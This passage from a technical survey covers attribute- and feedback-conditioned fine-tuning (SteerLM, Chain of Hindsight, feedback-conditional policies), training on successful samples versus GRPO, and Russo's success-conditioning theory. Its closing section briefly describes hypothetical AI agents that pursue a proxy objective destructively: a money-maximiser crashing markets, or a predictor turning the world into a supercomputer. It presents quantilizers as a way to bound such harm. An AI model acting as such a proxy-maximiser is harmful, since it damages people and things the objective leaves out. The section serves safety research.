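2. **Relabel the training data.** The attribute model scores all 48,800 Open Assistant conversations again, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters. It also scores 348,600 conversations from an Anthropic dataset that had no attribute ratings.
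3. **Fine-tune on the prompt plus the scores.** A second language model learns to predict each reply, good or bad.
4. **Repeat on the model's own samples.** The fine-tuned model writes several replies to each prompt, with the requested quality set to 9. The attribute model scores them, and the policy trains on each reply with the scores it received, not the ones requested.

The last two steps are return conditioning with seven scores instead of a single return. The scores describe only one reply, so they don't measure how the conversation continues.

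### One prompt at two settings

In most of their tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. The model then receives this line with the prompt:

`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

In one SteerLM example, the same network answered the prompt "What's a good way to spend a day?" with only the humour value in the input changed. With humour between 0 and 3, it gave a long list of activities. With humour at 9, it answered "By spending it with you, of course!"

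The toxicity setting had a weaker effect. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad replies, raising it from 0 to 9 increased the average Perspective API score from 0.063 to 0.104. ChatGPT scored 0.066. Dong and colleagues suggest that game characters and safety testing might need toxic replies, and that developers could lock such settings for other users.

Separate scores also allow requests that a single score can't express. Suppose the data contain 100 replies to similar prompts:

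| | Long | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 30 | 10 |
| Unhelpful | 10 | 50 |

A model conditioned only on "helpful" writes a long reply 75% of the time. If it is also conditioned on "brief", it imitates the ten training replies that are both helpful and brief.

### The 2023 evaluation

Dong and colleagues used 80 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark, a set of open-ended questions. GPT-4 scored each model's replies alongside those of ChatGPT 3.5.

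| Model | Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, 43 billion parameters | Attribute conditioning | 104.2% |
| SteerLM, 13 billion | Attribute conditioning | 102.6% |
| Guanaco, 65 billion | Cloning of top-rated replies | 102.4% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | RLHF | 100% |
| Open Assistant LLaMA, 30 billion | RLHF | 94.2% |
| Open Assistant LLaMA, 30 billion | Cloning | 93.2% |

Twelve volunteers also ranked replies from the larger SteerLM model, ChatGPT and Guanaco without knowing which model wrote each one. Their rankings imply that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 59% of the time, but the 95% intervals for the two models' ratings overlap heavily. SteerLM's replies were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favour long replies.

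These results show that SteerLM could produce a competitive chat model in 2023, but not that conditioning matches RLHF, because the models differed in size, pretraining and data. The one open RLHF model was a weak baseline, hardly better than its cloned counterpart. Guanaco is a more interesting comparison because it used the same Open Assistant conversations but cloned only the top-rated reply at each point. With this simple filter, it performed nearly as well as SteerLM.

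Tests with parts of the method removed support a similar conclusion. Plain fine-tuning on Open Assistant scored 79.7%, and adding the human ratings as inputs raised this to 96.2%. Training on only the 3,400 best replies, still with ratings, raised it to 98.1%. Replacing the human ratings with the attribute model's predictions raised it to 102.7%, adding the extra data to 103.7%, and the second round to 104.2%. The labels clearly helped, but Dong and colleagues did not train on the 3,400 best replies without labels, so filtering might explain much of the gain from 79.7% to 96.2%.

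### Correlated attributes, missing combinations and wrong scores

Attributes that are strongly correlated in the training data are hard to set separately. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected a dataset with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity. A model trained on this data therefore has far more examples to learn from for helpful but brief replies than for helpful but incorrect ones.

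Many combinations never occur in the training data. Seven scores with ten levels each make ten million combinations, but SteerLM's training set had about 400,000 conversations, which would cover only 4% of the combinations even if each conversation had a different one. The network must extrapolate for the rest, as with a return that nobody achieved. In its second round, SteerLM requests only combinations that occur in the labelled data, but users can request others.

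The policy also learns the attribute model's mistakes, and the same labelling error rate does far more harm when the requested combination is rare. In the table of 100 replies, suppose the attribute model labels 10% of unhelpful replies as helpful. Then one in 31 of the long replies labelled helpful is unhelpful, compared with five in 15 of the brief ones. A third of the policy's replies to a request for "helpful and brief" would therefore be unhelpful.

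The reliability of the human ratings limits the attribute model in turn. When NVIDIA collected a second dataset, HelpSteer2, annotators' initial agreement on helpfulness was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better instructions and filtering raised it to 0.79. For coherence, agreement rose only from 0.17 to 0.43.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes a different problem, found in an outside test of SteerLM. The version tested produced text that drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. It obtained its training replies differently from the original, so the result raises a concern about SteerLM's robustness but is not a failed replication.

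### What NVIDIA did next

NVIDIA continued with the method for a while. In the HelpSteer work, Wang and colleagues got better results by replacing the attribute model with one that outputs numbers directly. They also dropped the second round because it helped very little. NVIDIA released the resulting 70-billion-parameter chat model, which let users adjust creativity, complexity and verbosity.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, then made a much fairer comparison with reinforcement learning. They started every method from the same Llama 3 70B base model and used the same attribute model as the source of rewards. They also introduced SteerLM 2.0, because the original training does not check whether the replies match the requested scores. The new version samples ten replies per prompt and gives each a target weight

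wᵢ ∝ P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is a sampled reply and a is the set of requested scores. P(a | x, y) comes from the attribute model, P(y | x) is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and Q′ is the original SteerLM model, which generated the samples. Training raises the probability of replies that are less likely than their weights imply and lowers it for the others. This moves the policy towards the ideal conditional distribution, but it requires sampling and scoring again, which SteerLM was meant to avoid.

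The comparison included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
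| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 had the highest score on MT Bench, where GPT-4 rates two-turn conversations, but the team also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep. On the other three tests, SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. DPO did best on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO did best on AlpacaEval. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, so the methods seem roughly level, with different strengths.

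The attribute model was a clearer success than the conditioned policy. A larger version trained on HelpSteer2 ranked first on RewardBench, a test of reward models, in June 2024. For DPO and PPO, the team combined three of its scores into one number (0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence). The detailed ratings were therefore also useful for ordinary reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's in-house models then used supervised fine-tuning, SteerLM, RLHF and DPO. NVIDIA's toolkit guide offers SteerLM as a simpler option but describes RLHF as "still responsible for most state-of-the-art chat models".

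### Rewards-in-Context: several reward scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) addressed the missing combinations more directly in *Rewards-in-Context*. Their method puts the scores from several reward models into the prompt, to one decimal place, and fine-tunes on all the replies. They found that most replies in their dialogue data had middling scores and few did well on two rewards at once.

The method therefore generates more of them. It requests the maximum score on every reward except one, for which it requests a random score within that reward's range. It then scores the replies, keeps those that reach roughly the top 30% on at least one reward, and trains the model again. At run time, users give each reward a weight, and a formula converts the weights into requested scores. With two rewards weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the model receives the maximum for the first and a value 60% of the way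 up the range for the second.

With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs than RLHF on pairs of rewards such as harmlessness and helpfulness. It took 153 GPU hours with two extra rounds, against 1,477 for RLHF. Much of the difference arises because RLHF needed five models, one for each set of reward weights, while Rewards-in-Context needed only one. Each RLHF model took about 295 hours, so for a single fixed preference Rewards-in-Context takes about half as long. The reward models that labelled the data also scored the results, which makes the quality comparison less convincing than one based on human ratings.

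Reinforcement learning can also produce an adjustable model. *Conditioned Language Policy* describes a way to fine-tune one model on several rewards so that users can change the trade-off between them at run time. Adjustability alone is therefore not a reason to prefer supervised conditioning.

### Chain of Hindsight: comparisons in words

A score describes one reply in isolation. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) instead trained a model on sequences that contain two replies to the same prompt, each preceded by feedback words such as "Bad" or "Good". When the model predicts the second reply, it conditions on the first reply and the difference in rating. The loss covers the replies but not the feedback words. Because the two replies are often similar, the model could learn to copy the first, so training hides up to 5% of the earlier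 tokens at random. At run time, the only feedback in the prompt is positive.

Seventy-five paid raters compared the results on models of about 6 billion parameters. The figures are averages over several criteria.

| Task | Opponent | Chain of Hindsight wins | Tie | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 24.0% | 30.8% |
| Summaries | One label per reply | 42.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
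| Dialogue | RLHF with PPO | 36.9% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| Dialogue | One label per reply | 36.8% | 41.0% | 22.1% |

The comparison seems to matter more than the wording of the feedback. When Liu and colleagues replaced their longer feedback phrases with a plain good-or-bad signal, raters still preferred the method to RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1%. The phrases were templates filled in from ratings, so these experiments did not test freely written comments. The advantage also depended on model size, and the smallest models did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

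### Conditioning on free comments

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a feedback-conditional policy, which conditions on the comments themselves. The model first trains on pairs of replies and comments, with the comment placed before the prompt. As with return conditioning, the ideal policy weights the starting model's probability of each reply by the chance that the reply would draw the requested comment. In a second stage, the model is given a positive comment, writes a reply, receives a new comment on it, and trains on the reply paired with the new comment. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses the same relabelling loop, but with returns instead of comments.

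Luo and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with comments from GPT-5-nano. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | First stage | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, then GRPO | 27.0 | 38.4 |
| Cloning of correct replies, then GRPO | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| Feedback-conditional policy | 28.8 | 38.7 |

On three tests of general reasoning, the feedback-conditional policy scored 47.8 and the best GRPO version scored 47.5. Without the online stage, the policy again did worse than the filter. The online score also depended on the settings. It was 35.3 with the default configuration used for further tests, and rose to 38.7 with four training steps per batch of new replies instead of one.

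This is good evidence that comments can replace scores as the training signal in a small model, but the comparison has two weaknesses. GRPO was trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, although checking the mathematics answers automatically would probably have given it a more accurate reward. The method also still relied on some scores and filters, since Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect reply per prompt for the first stage and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments were positive.

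On one mathematics test, the model's accuracy was 68.5% with a positive comment and 17.1% with a negative one. A comment that described a reply as correct but with unnecessary code raised the share of replies containing code from 23% to 74%. It also reduced accuracy to 53.9%, even though it specified a correct answer. Correlated attributes therefore remain a problem when the request is in words.

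Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep the online stage of training stable. When the model was asked for a concise reply and wrote one, the new comment praised its conciseness, and training then made later replies even shorter. This problem is awkward for a method whose appeal includes asking for helpful but brief text.

### The 2026 successors

Several later methods use comments differently. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes between feedback as a goal and feedback as a state. A goal comment, such as "correct and clear", describes the reply the user wants, while a state comment, such as "the second step divides by zero", describes an attempt the model has already made and helps it write a better one.

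*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach. The model writes a draft, receives a comment and writes a revision, and GRPO trains it on both versions. The model needs no comment at run time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) keeps the usual reinforcement learning objective and adds a supervised loss for predicting the comment, so that failed attempts provide a detailed training signal. *More Than a Score* (2026) also describes recent work that combines written critiques with numerical rewards.

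These methods supplement the numerical reward, whereas Luo and colleagues proposed replacing it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

### Whether conditioning matches reinforcement learning

In the two best comparisons, HelpSteer2 for chat and the feedback-conditional policy for reasoning, conditioning performed about as well as reinforcement learning. In both, the version of conditioning that did this well sampled new replies during training and scored or commented on them. Neither comparison covers long tasks with tools, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards. There is no comparable evidence that conditioning alone would match reinforcement learning in the strongest current models.

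Published recipes have mostly used preference training and reinforcement learning rather than SteerLM. NVIDIA is the main exception, though it used SteerLM alongside other methods. Wang and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on ten million samples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while most other developers disclose little about their preference data.

Developers have not published a direct explanation for this choice, but the results suggest some reasons. Conditioning loses much of its simplicity when it has to go beyond the limits of a fixed dataset. When a program can check an answer, a single number captures most of what the developer wants. Chat users can also ask for brevity or humour in ordinary words, without a separate scale for each. Attribute conditioning is still useful when a developer needs repeatable settings, such as a fixed level of formality, and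 has enough examples of the combinations users will request.

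## Training on successful samples: what one round and many rounds achieve

When a program can check the answer to a problem, a language model can produce its own training data. The developer samples several answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. This is success conditioning applied to the model's own output. In theory, one exact round never lowers the success rate, though it can raise it very little, and repeated rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions the model already takes.

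### Sampling, checking and fine-tuning

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) is an early version of this for reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each problem, then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. For problems that are too hard for the model, STaR can include the answer in the prompt and have the model write reasoning that leads to it.

A simpler procedure has two common names, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RAFT. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe it in three steps:

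1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score the answers and keep those with the highest reward, which usually means the correct ones.
3. Fine-tune the current model to predict the answers that remain, and repeat.

STaR, by contrast, generates one answer per problem and restarts from the original pretrained model in every round.

Developers often combine this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train recommendation models that each specialize in a separate domain. The developers then fine-tune a single model on successful answers sampled from each specialist.

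### Comparisons with policy-gradient training

The usual alternative is GRPO, which also learns from the wrong answers. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and −1 and one correct answer in four, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

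Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics problems. Their variant of RAFT, called RAFT++, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips extreme ratios. The figures are average accuracies on three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
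| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ trained only on correct answers and came within a point of GRPO on both models. It also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its progress then slowed because its answers had become much less varied, leaving it fewer new solutions to discover. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the answers more varied and improved the later results.

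Incorrect answers seem to help mainly by preserving this variety. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only correct or only incorrect answers harmed reasoning. Training on only correct answers quickly made the output shorter and more uniform, while training on only incorrect ones made it longer and kept it varied.

Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms plain Reinforce mostly because it ignores prompts whose answers are all wrong. Removing those prompts from Reinforce helped a lot. But subtracting the group's mean reward also removes those prompts' effect on the gradient, and that change alone did not improve the reward, so the explanation seems incomplete.

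A later comparison was less favourable to training on successful samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a synthetic counting task, with hypotheses fixed in advance. GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points with selected prompts, 8.4 with easy ones and 9.2 with a mixture. The fine-tuned model scored 2.7 points lower with selected prompts than with the full mixture. Three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

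The number of rounds may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples for every batch of 1,024 prompts and ran well over 100 iterations. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that, without negative examples, the training objective keeps a model close to the policy that produced its data, which limits progress until new samples are drawn. But the tasks and models also differ, and the counting study covers only one task, one model and three training runs per method. Neither study shows how the methods compare on the strongest current models.

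### A bound that loosens during training

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training on a fixed set of successes gradually departs from reinforcement learning. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the current model and p₀(τ) its probability under the policy that generated the data. The expected reward of the current model is the average of

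R(τ) · p(τ)/p₀(τ)

over the old policy's trajectories. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for any positive x, this average is at least

average of R(τ) log p(τ) + constant

When R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first term is the usual fine-tuning objective on the successful samples, up to a constant factor. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

The bound is exact when the two policies agree and gets looser as they diverge. If training makes a correct answer twice as likely, the corresponding factor in the bound is 1 + log 2 = 1.69, and if it makes the answer ten times as likely, the factor is only 3.3. The fine-tuning objective therefore undervalues large changes, even when they are improvements.

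Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each success by q(τ)/p₀(τ), where q is a distribution that moves towards the current policy during training. They limit the weights because extreme ones make training unstable. A model trained with their method, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and correctly answered 64.1% of the science questions in GPQA. Both scores were higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

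AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues left the benchmark out of their tests because its results were too noisy. In a different setup, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports just 17.6% for the same method on AIME 2024, so the headline score probably depends heavily on the starting model and the data.

### What one round optimizes

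Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact account of a single round with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the samples. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is its chance of success from state s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after action a. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates successful episodes is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a)/V(s) = π₀(a | s) · [1 + A(s, a)/V(s)]

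Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state:

- **Relative advantage** is the average advantage of the actions π₊ chooses, divided by V(s). Advantages here are those under π₀.
- **Policy change** is the chi-squared divergence from π₀ to π₊, the average of (π₊(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1)² under π₀.
- **Action-influence** is the variance of Q(s, a) over the actions π₀ takes, divided by V(s)². It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success.

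The proof is short. According to the formula for π₊, the ratio π₊/π₀ minus 1 is A/V, so the policy change is the average of (A/V)² under π₀. Action-influence is the same average, because A is the difference between Q and its mean V. For the relative advantage, average A/V under π₊:

Σₐ π₀(a | s) · [1 + A(s, a)/V(s)] · A(s, a)/V(s)

The part without the square is zero, because advantages average to zero under π₀. Only the average of (A/V)² remains.

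The identity shows how little one round can achieve. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and π₀ chooses them equally often. Then V is 0.5, A/V is −0.01 for the first action and 0.01 for the second, and the action-influence is 0.0001. After one round, the policy chooses the better action 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. The best possible rate is 0.505, so the round closes 1% of the gap. With enough data, an analyst could compare the two success rates and always choose the better action.

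The gain is much larger when the actions differ more. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a rarely chosen action succeeds 90% of the time and the alternative succeeds 10% of the time. The action-influence is 1.78, so one round raises the overall success rate by 178%, from 18% to 50%.

In tasks with several decisions, the relative rise in V(s) is at least the action-influence at s. Exact success conditioning therefore cannot lower the chance of success from any state, even in a random environment.

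### The implicit trust region

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) maximizes an estimate of the improvement while limiting the KL divergence from the old policy. Russo shows that success conditioning exactly solves a similar problem, with a limit on the chi-squared divergence instead. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to s under π₀, and d₊(s) the number in its successful episodes. The policy π₊ maximizes

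Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to

Σₛ d₊(s) χ²(π, π₀) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) · action-influence(s)

To prove this, Russo rewrites the objective as an average of (π/π₀ − 1) · (A/V), weighted by d₊. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The constraint keeps the first factor's root mean square from exceeding the second's, and π₊ reaches the resulting maximum because it makes the two factors equal.

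This problem has no temperature, since the data determine how far the policy may move. The chi-squared limit also restricts increases in the probability of rare actions more tightly than a KL limit does. If π₀ takes an action one time in a million, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows its probability to rise to about 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 allows about 9.5%. However, the chi-squared limit lets a policy abandon other actions and concentrate on one that was already common.

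Because policy change equals relative advantage, a developer can estimate the improvement before deploying the new policy by comparing the two policies' action probabilities on successful episodes. This requires no new samples or rewards. Russo notes that nobody has yet established how well this works in large-scale training, where the fit is imperfect.

In theory, one round of training can achieve more on text than the bandit suggests. With a reliable checker, success on a mathematics problem depends only on the answer, so a policy that exactly matched π₀'s successful answers would always succeed on any prompt that π₀ sometimes solves. Real models fall far short of this because choosing the right token in every partial solution amounts to knowing how to solve the problem. A few correct samples per prompt teach a network only part of that, and it then has to generalize to new problems.

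Russo also shows that when transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, an imperfectly fitted policy's success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess prediction loss over a whole answer. An excess loss of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

### The link to REINFORCE

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, estimates how a small change in the parameters affects the expected reward. The gradient is the average, over the current policy's own episodes, of

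R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

When rewards are 0 or 1, failed episodes contribute nothing to the REINFORCE gradient, so it equals the average log-likelihood gradient over successful episodes multiplied by the success rate. The first fine-tuning step on successful samples therefore goes in the same direction as a REINFORCE step and differs only in size.

If the developer draws new samples after every step, the two methods are the same. If the developer keeps training on the old samples, later steps move the model towards π₊ for the policy that generated those samples and no longer follow the gradient of the current policy's success rate. Reusing samples can still be worthwhile, because generating and checking answers often takes more resources than extra training steps.

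Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives failures a negative weight but does not change the expected REINFORCE gradient. The practical benefit of training on wrong answers must therefore come from other factors, such as the small number of samples per prompt or the reuse of each batch for several steps.

### Return thresholds and faithful labels

Many tasks have numerical returns instead of success and failure. A common solution is to count an episode as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. This replaces the original objective with a proxy, and raising the success rate may lower the average return.

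Russo measures the trade-off against faithful labels, which preserve the original objective. Faithful labeling rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels an episode with rescaled return Y a "success" with probability Y. The probability of success is then the expected rescaled return, so the guarantee of improvement applies again. Keeping every episode and weighting it by Y would give the same policy with less noise.

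In the two-action example, dividing the returns by 3 gives the safe action a success probability of 1/3 and the gamble 1/4. One round of training on successful samples reduces the gamble's share from 50% to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/3) = 43%. The table compares this scaling with two thresholds, assuming each round draws new samples.

| An episode counts as successful | Gamble after one round | Gamble after ten rounds |
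|---|---|---|
| With probability return/3 | 43% | 5% |
| If the return is above 0 | 20% | about 0.0001% |
| If the return is above 1 | 100% | 100% |

The lower threshold works much faster than faithful labels because it distinguishes the two actions more sharply. The higher threshold distinguishes them even more sharply, but in the wrong direction. Russo's formula separates these effects: the improvement from a proxy, relative to that from faithful labels, is

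√(proxy's action-influence / faithful action-influence) × correlation

where the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success. For the lower threshold, this is 4.2 × 1. For the higher one it is 7 × (−1), so the expected return falls by seven times as much as faithful labels would raise it.

Russo's larger example has 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them each return 0.5 on average, but their individual returns are mostly close to 0 or 1. The remaining action reliably returns about 0.9. The old policy chooses all actions equally often, so it chooses the reliable one 1% of the time. One round of training raises this to about 1.8% with faithful labels, or to about 3% with a threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 0.99 lowers it to about 0.2%, because the volatile actions exceed 0.99 more often than the reliable one.

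A weakness of faithful labels is that they depend on the full range of possible returns. If a return of −100 were possible somewhere in the two-action task, rescaling from −100 to 3 would give the safe action a success probability of 98.1% and the gamble 97.8%, and one round would leave the probability of choosing the gamble at 49.9%. This helps explain why people prefer thresholds, although choosing a good one requires some knowledge of how returns vary.

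### Repeating the update

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges to an optimal policy. In October 2026, Brun and Sun answered this in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. Each round applies

πₖ₊₁(a | s) = πₖ(a | s) · Qₖ(s, a)/Vₖ(s)

where Qₖ and Vₖ are the exact values under the current policy πₖ. The theorem covers non-negative numerical rewards as well as success and failure. It assumes finitely many states and actions, well-behaved values, and a positive initial value in every state. The values then converge to those of the best policy that uses only actions π₀ already takes.

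Values never fall from one round to the next and cannot exceed the optimum, so they approach a limit. If some recorded action were still better than average in that limit, each update would multiply its probability by a factor above 1, and the probability would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The limit therefore satisfies the equation for an optimal policy restricted to the recorded actions.

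With a single decision, k rounds give each action a probability proportional to its initial probability times its mean return to the power k. After ten rounds in the two-action example, that last factor is 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. Weighting the original samples once by the tenth power of their returns would instead give the gamble an average weight of (1/4) · 3¹⁰ = 14,762. Several small steps can therefore be safer than one large one, because collecting new samples in every round applies the power to each action's mean return rather than to individual lucky returns.

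For one decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the optimum grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), but more rounds are needed when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. In the bandit with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, closing half the gap to the optimum takes 55 rounds, and closing 98% of it takes 230. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, one round raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.89.

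For longer problems with discounted rewards, the bound grows as (1/ε)ᵖ, where p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. If γ = 0.9 and the best initial action in the worst state is worth 0.5, p is about 98 in the simplest version of the bound, which is far too large to predict practical training times. Brun and Sun acknowledge that standard dynamic programming has much faster guarantees, and that success conditioning may do better on typical problems than in the worst case.

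*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, by Štrupl and colleagues, had already shown that reward-weighted regression with linear weights, which makes the same update, converges to an optimal policy. That proof also covers continuous states and actions, but requires strictly positive rewards and an initial policy that can take every action. It shows that the remaining gap eventually shrinks at least geometrically, but doesn't give the number of rounds before that rate applies, whereas Brun and Sun's bounds apply from the first round.

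These theorems are consistent with the finding that upside-down reinforcement learning can make an optimal policy worse. They hold only for a fixed definition of success, whereas relabelling counts an episode that missed its command as a success at something else. Even with a fixed definition, training converges towards the policy that is optimal for the chosen labels, so a threshold of 1 in the two-action example still leads to a policy that always gambles.

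### Actions the first policy rarely takes

The restriction to existing actions can still limit language models, even though they give almost every token some probability. The theorem assumes exact values, but a developer has only a limited number of samples. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, four samples will contain no correct answer 99.6% of the time, and the prompt then adds nothing to training. Training on successes can also make the output so uniform that useful alternatives no longer appear.

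How much this restriction matters depends on what the starting model can do. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly reranks tokens that were already likely under the starting model, at a small number of uncertain points. Its method uses the starting model's samples to adjust the model only at those points, and the results match or exceed those of reinforcement learning at a small fraction of the cost. If this holds more widely, the restriction matters little on problems the model can sometimes solve. It is still a serious limit on problems the model almost never solves.

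## When a return-conditioned predictor acts like a far-sighted optimizer

A return-conditioned policy learns from a loss that scores one recorded action at a time, yet it can act to obtain a reward hundreds of steps away. Neither the loss nor this behaviour shows whether the network plans, that is, internally works out where different actions would lead. In a deterministic environment, there is a limit to how much more common one exact round of conditioning can make a behaviour than it was in the data. Randomness in the environment can remove this limit, as can several common techniques.

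### The same loss with another label

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait 100 steps for a reward of 10, and the behaviour policy chose each option half the time. If each decision is labelled with its return-to-go, waiting is labelled 10 and taking the immediate reward is labelled 1, so a policy conditioned on 10 always waits. If each decision is labelled with only the next reward, waiting is labelled 0 and taking the immediate reward is labelled 1, so a policy conditioned on 1 always takes the immediate reward. The network, loss, states and actions are the same in both cases.

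The effect is milder in the corridor. From cells A and B, the next reward is always 0, so a policy conditioned on the highest available next reward still chooses its direction there with equal odds and moves down reliably only from C. Starting from B, it collects the reward two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for plain cloning and every time for the policy conditioned on a return of 1.

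A loss computed on one step can therefore produce either a short-sighted or a far-sighted policy, depending on how much future reward the label covers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) uses "myopic" in a different sense, for a predictor that makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. A return-conditioned policy can be myopic in this sense and still wait for the reward of 10, because waiting is the correct prediction of the actions that came before a return of 10.

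Far-sighted behaviour doesn't require planning either. In the corridor, a lookup table could store the policy conditioned on a return of 1, which is three probabilities, one for each cell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the Decision Transformer close to imitation learning and the Trajectory Transformer close to a learned simulator with a planner. The Trajectory Transformer plans by explicitly searching over predicted futures, so its planning can be identified without looking inside the network.

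### How far one round can move the policy

Let E be the event that the user conditions on, such as a return above some threshold, and let p be its probability in the data. Suppose that the starting state is fixed, transitions are deterministic, and the policy reads the history and fits the data perfectly. For every trajectory τ in which E occurs,

P(τ | E) = P(τ) / p

and every other trajectory has probability zero. Because the actions determine everything that happens, running the policy reproduces exactly this distribution. No trajectory becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was in the data. If one recorded episode in 10,000 damages something valuable and E has a probability of 1/10, at most one in 1,000 of the policy's episodes will do the same damage.

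The quantilizer has the same guarantee. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with an agent that tries only to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the utility function leaves out some cost, the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution.

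*explained simply quantilizers* puts Taylor's optimality theorem in plain words: if all you know about the true cost is that the base policy keeps it bounded on average, no other method gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. It also describes a simple approximation, sampling N actions from the base policy and taking the best, which makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy.

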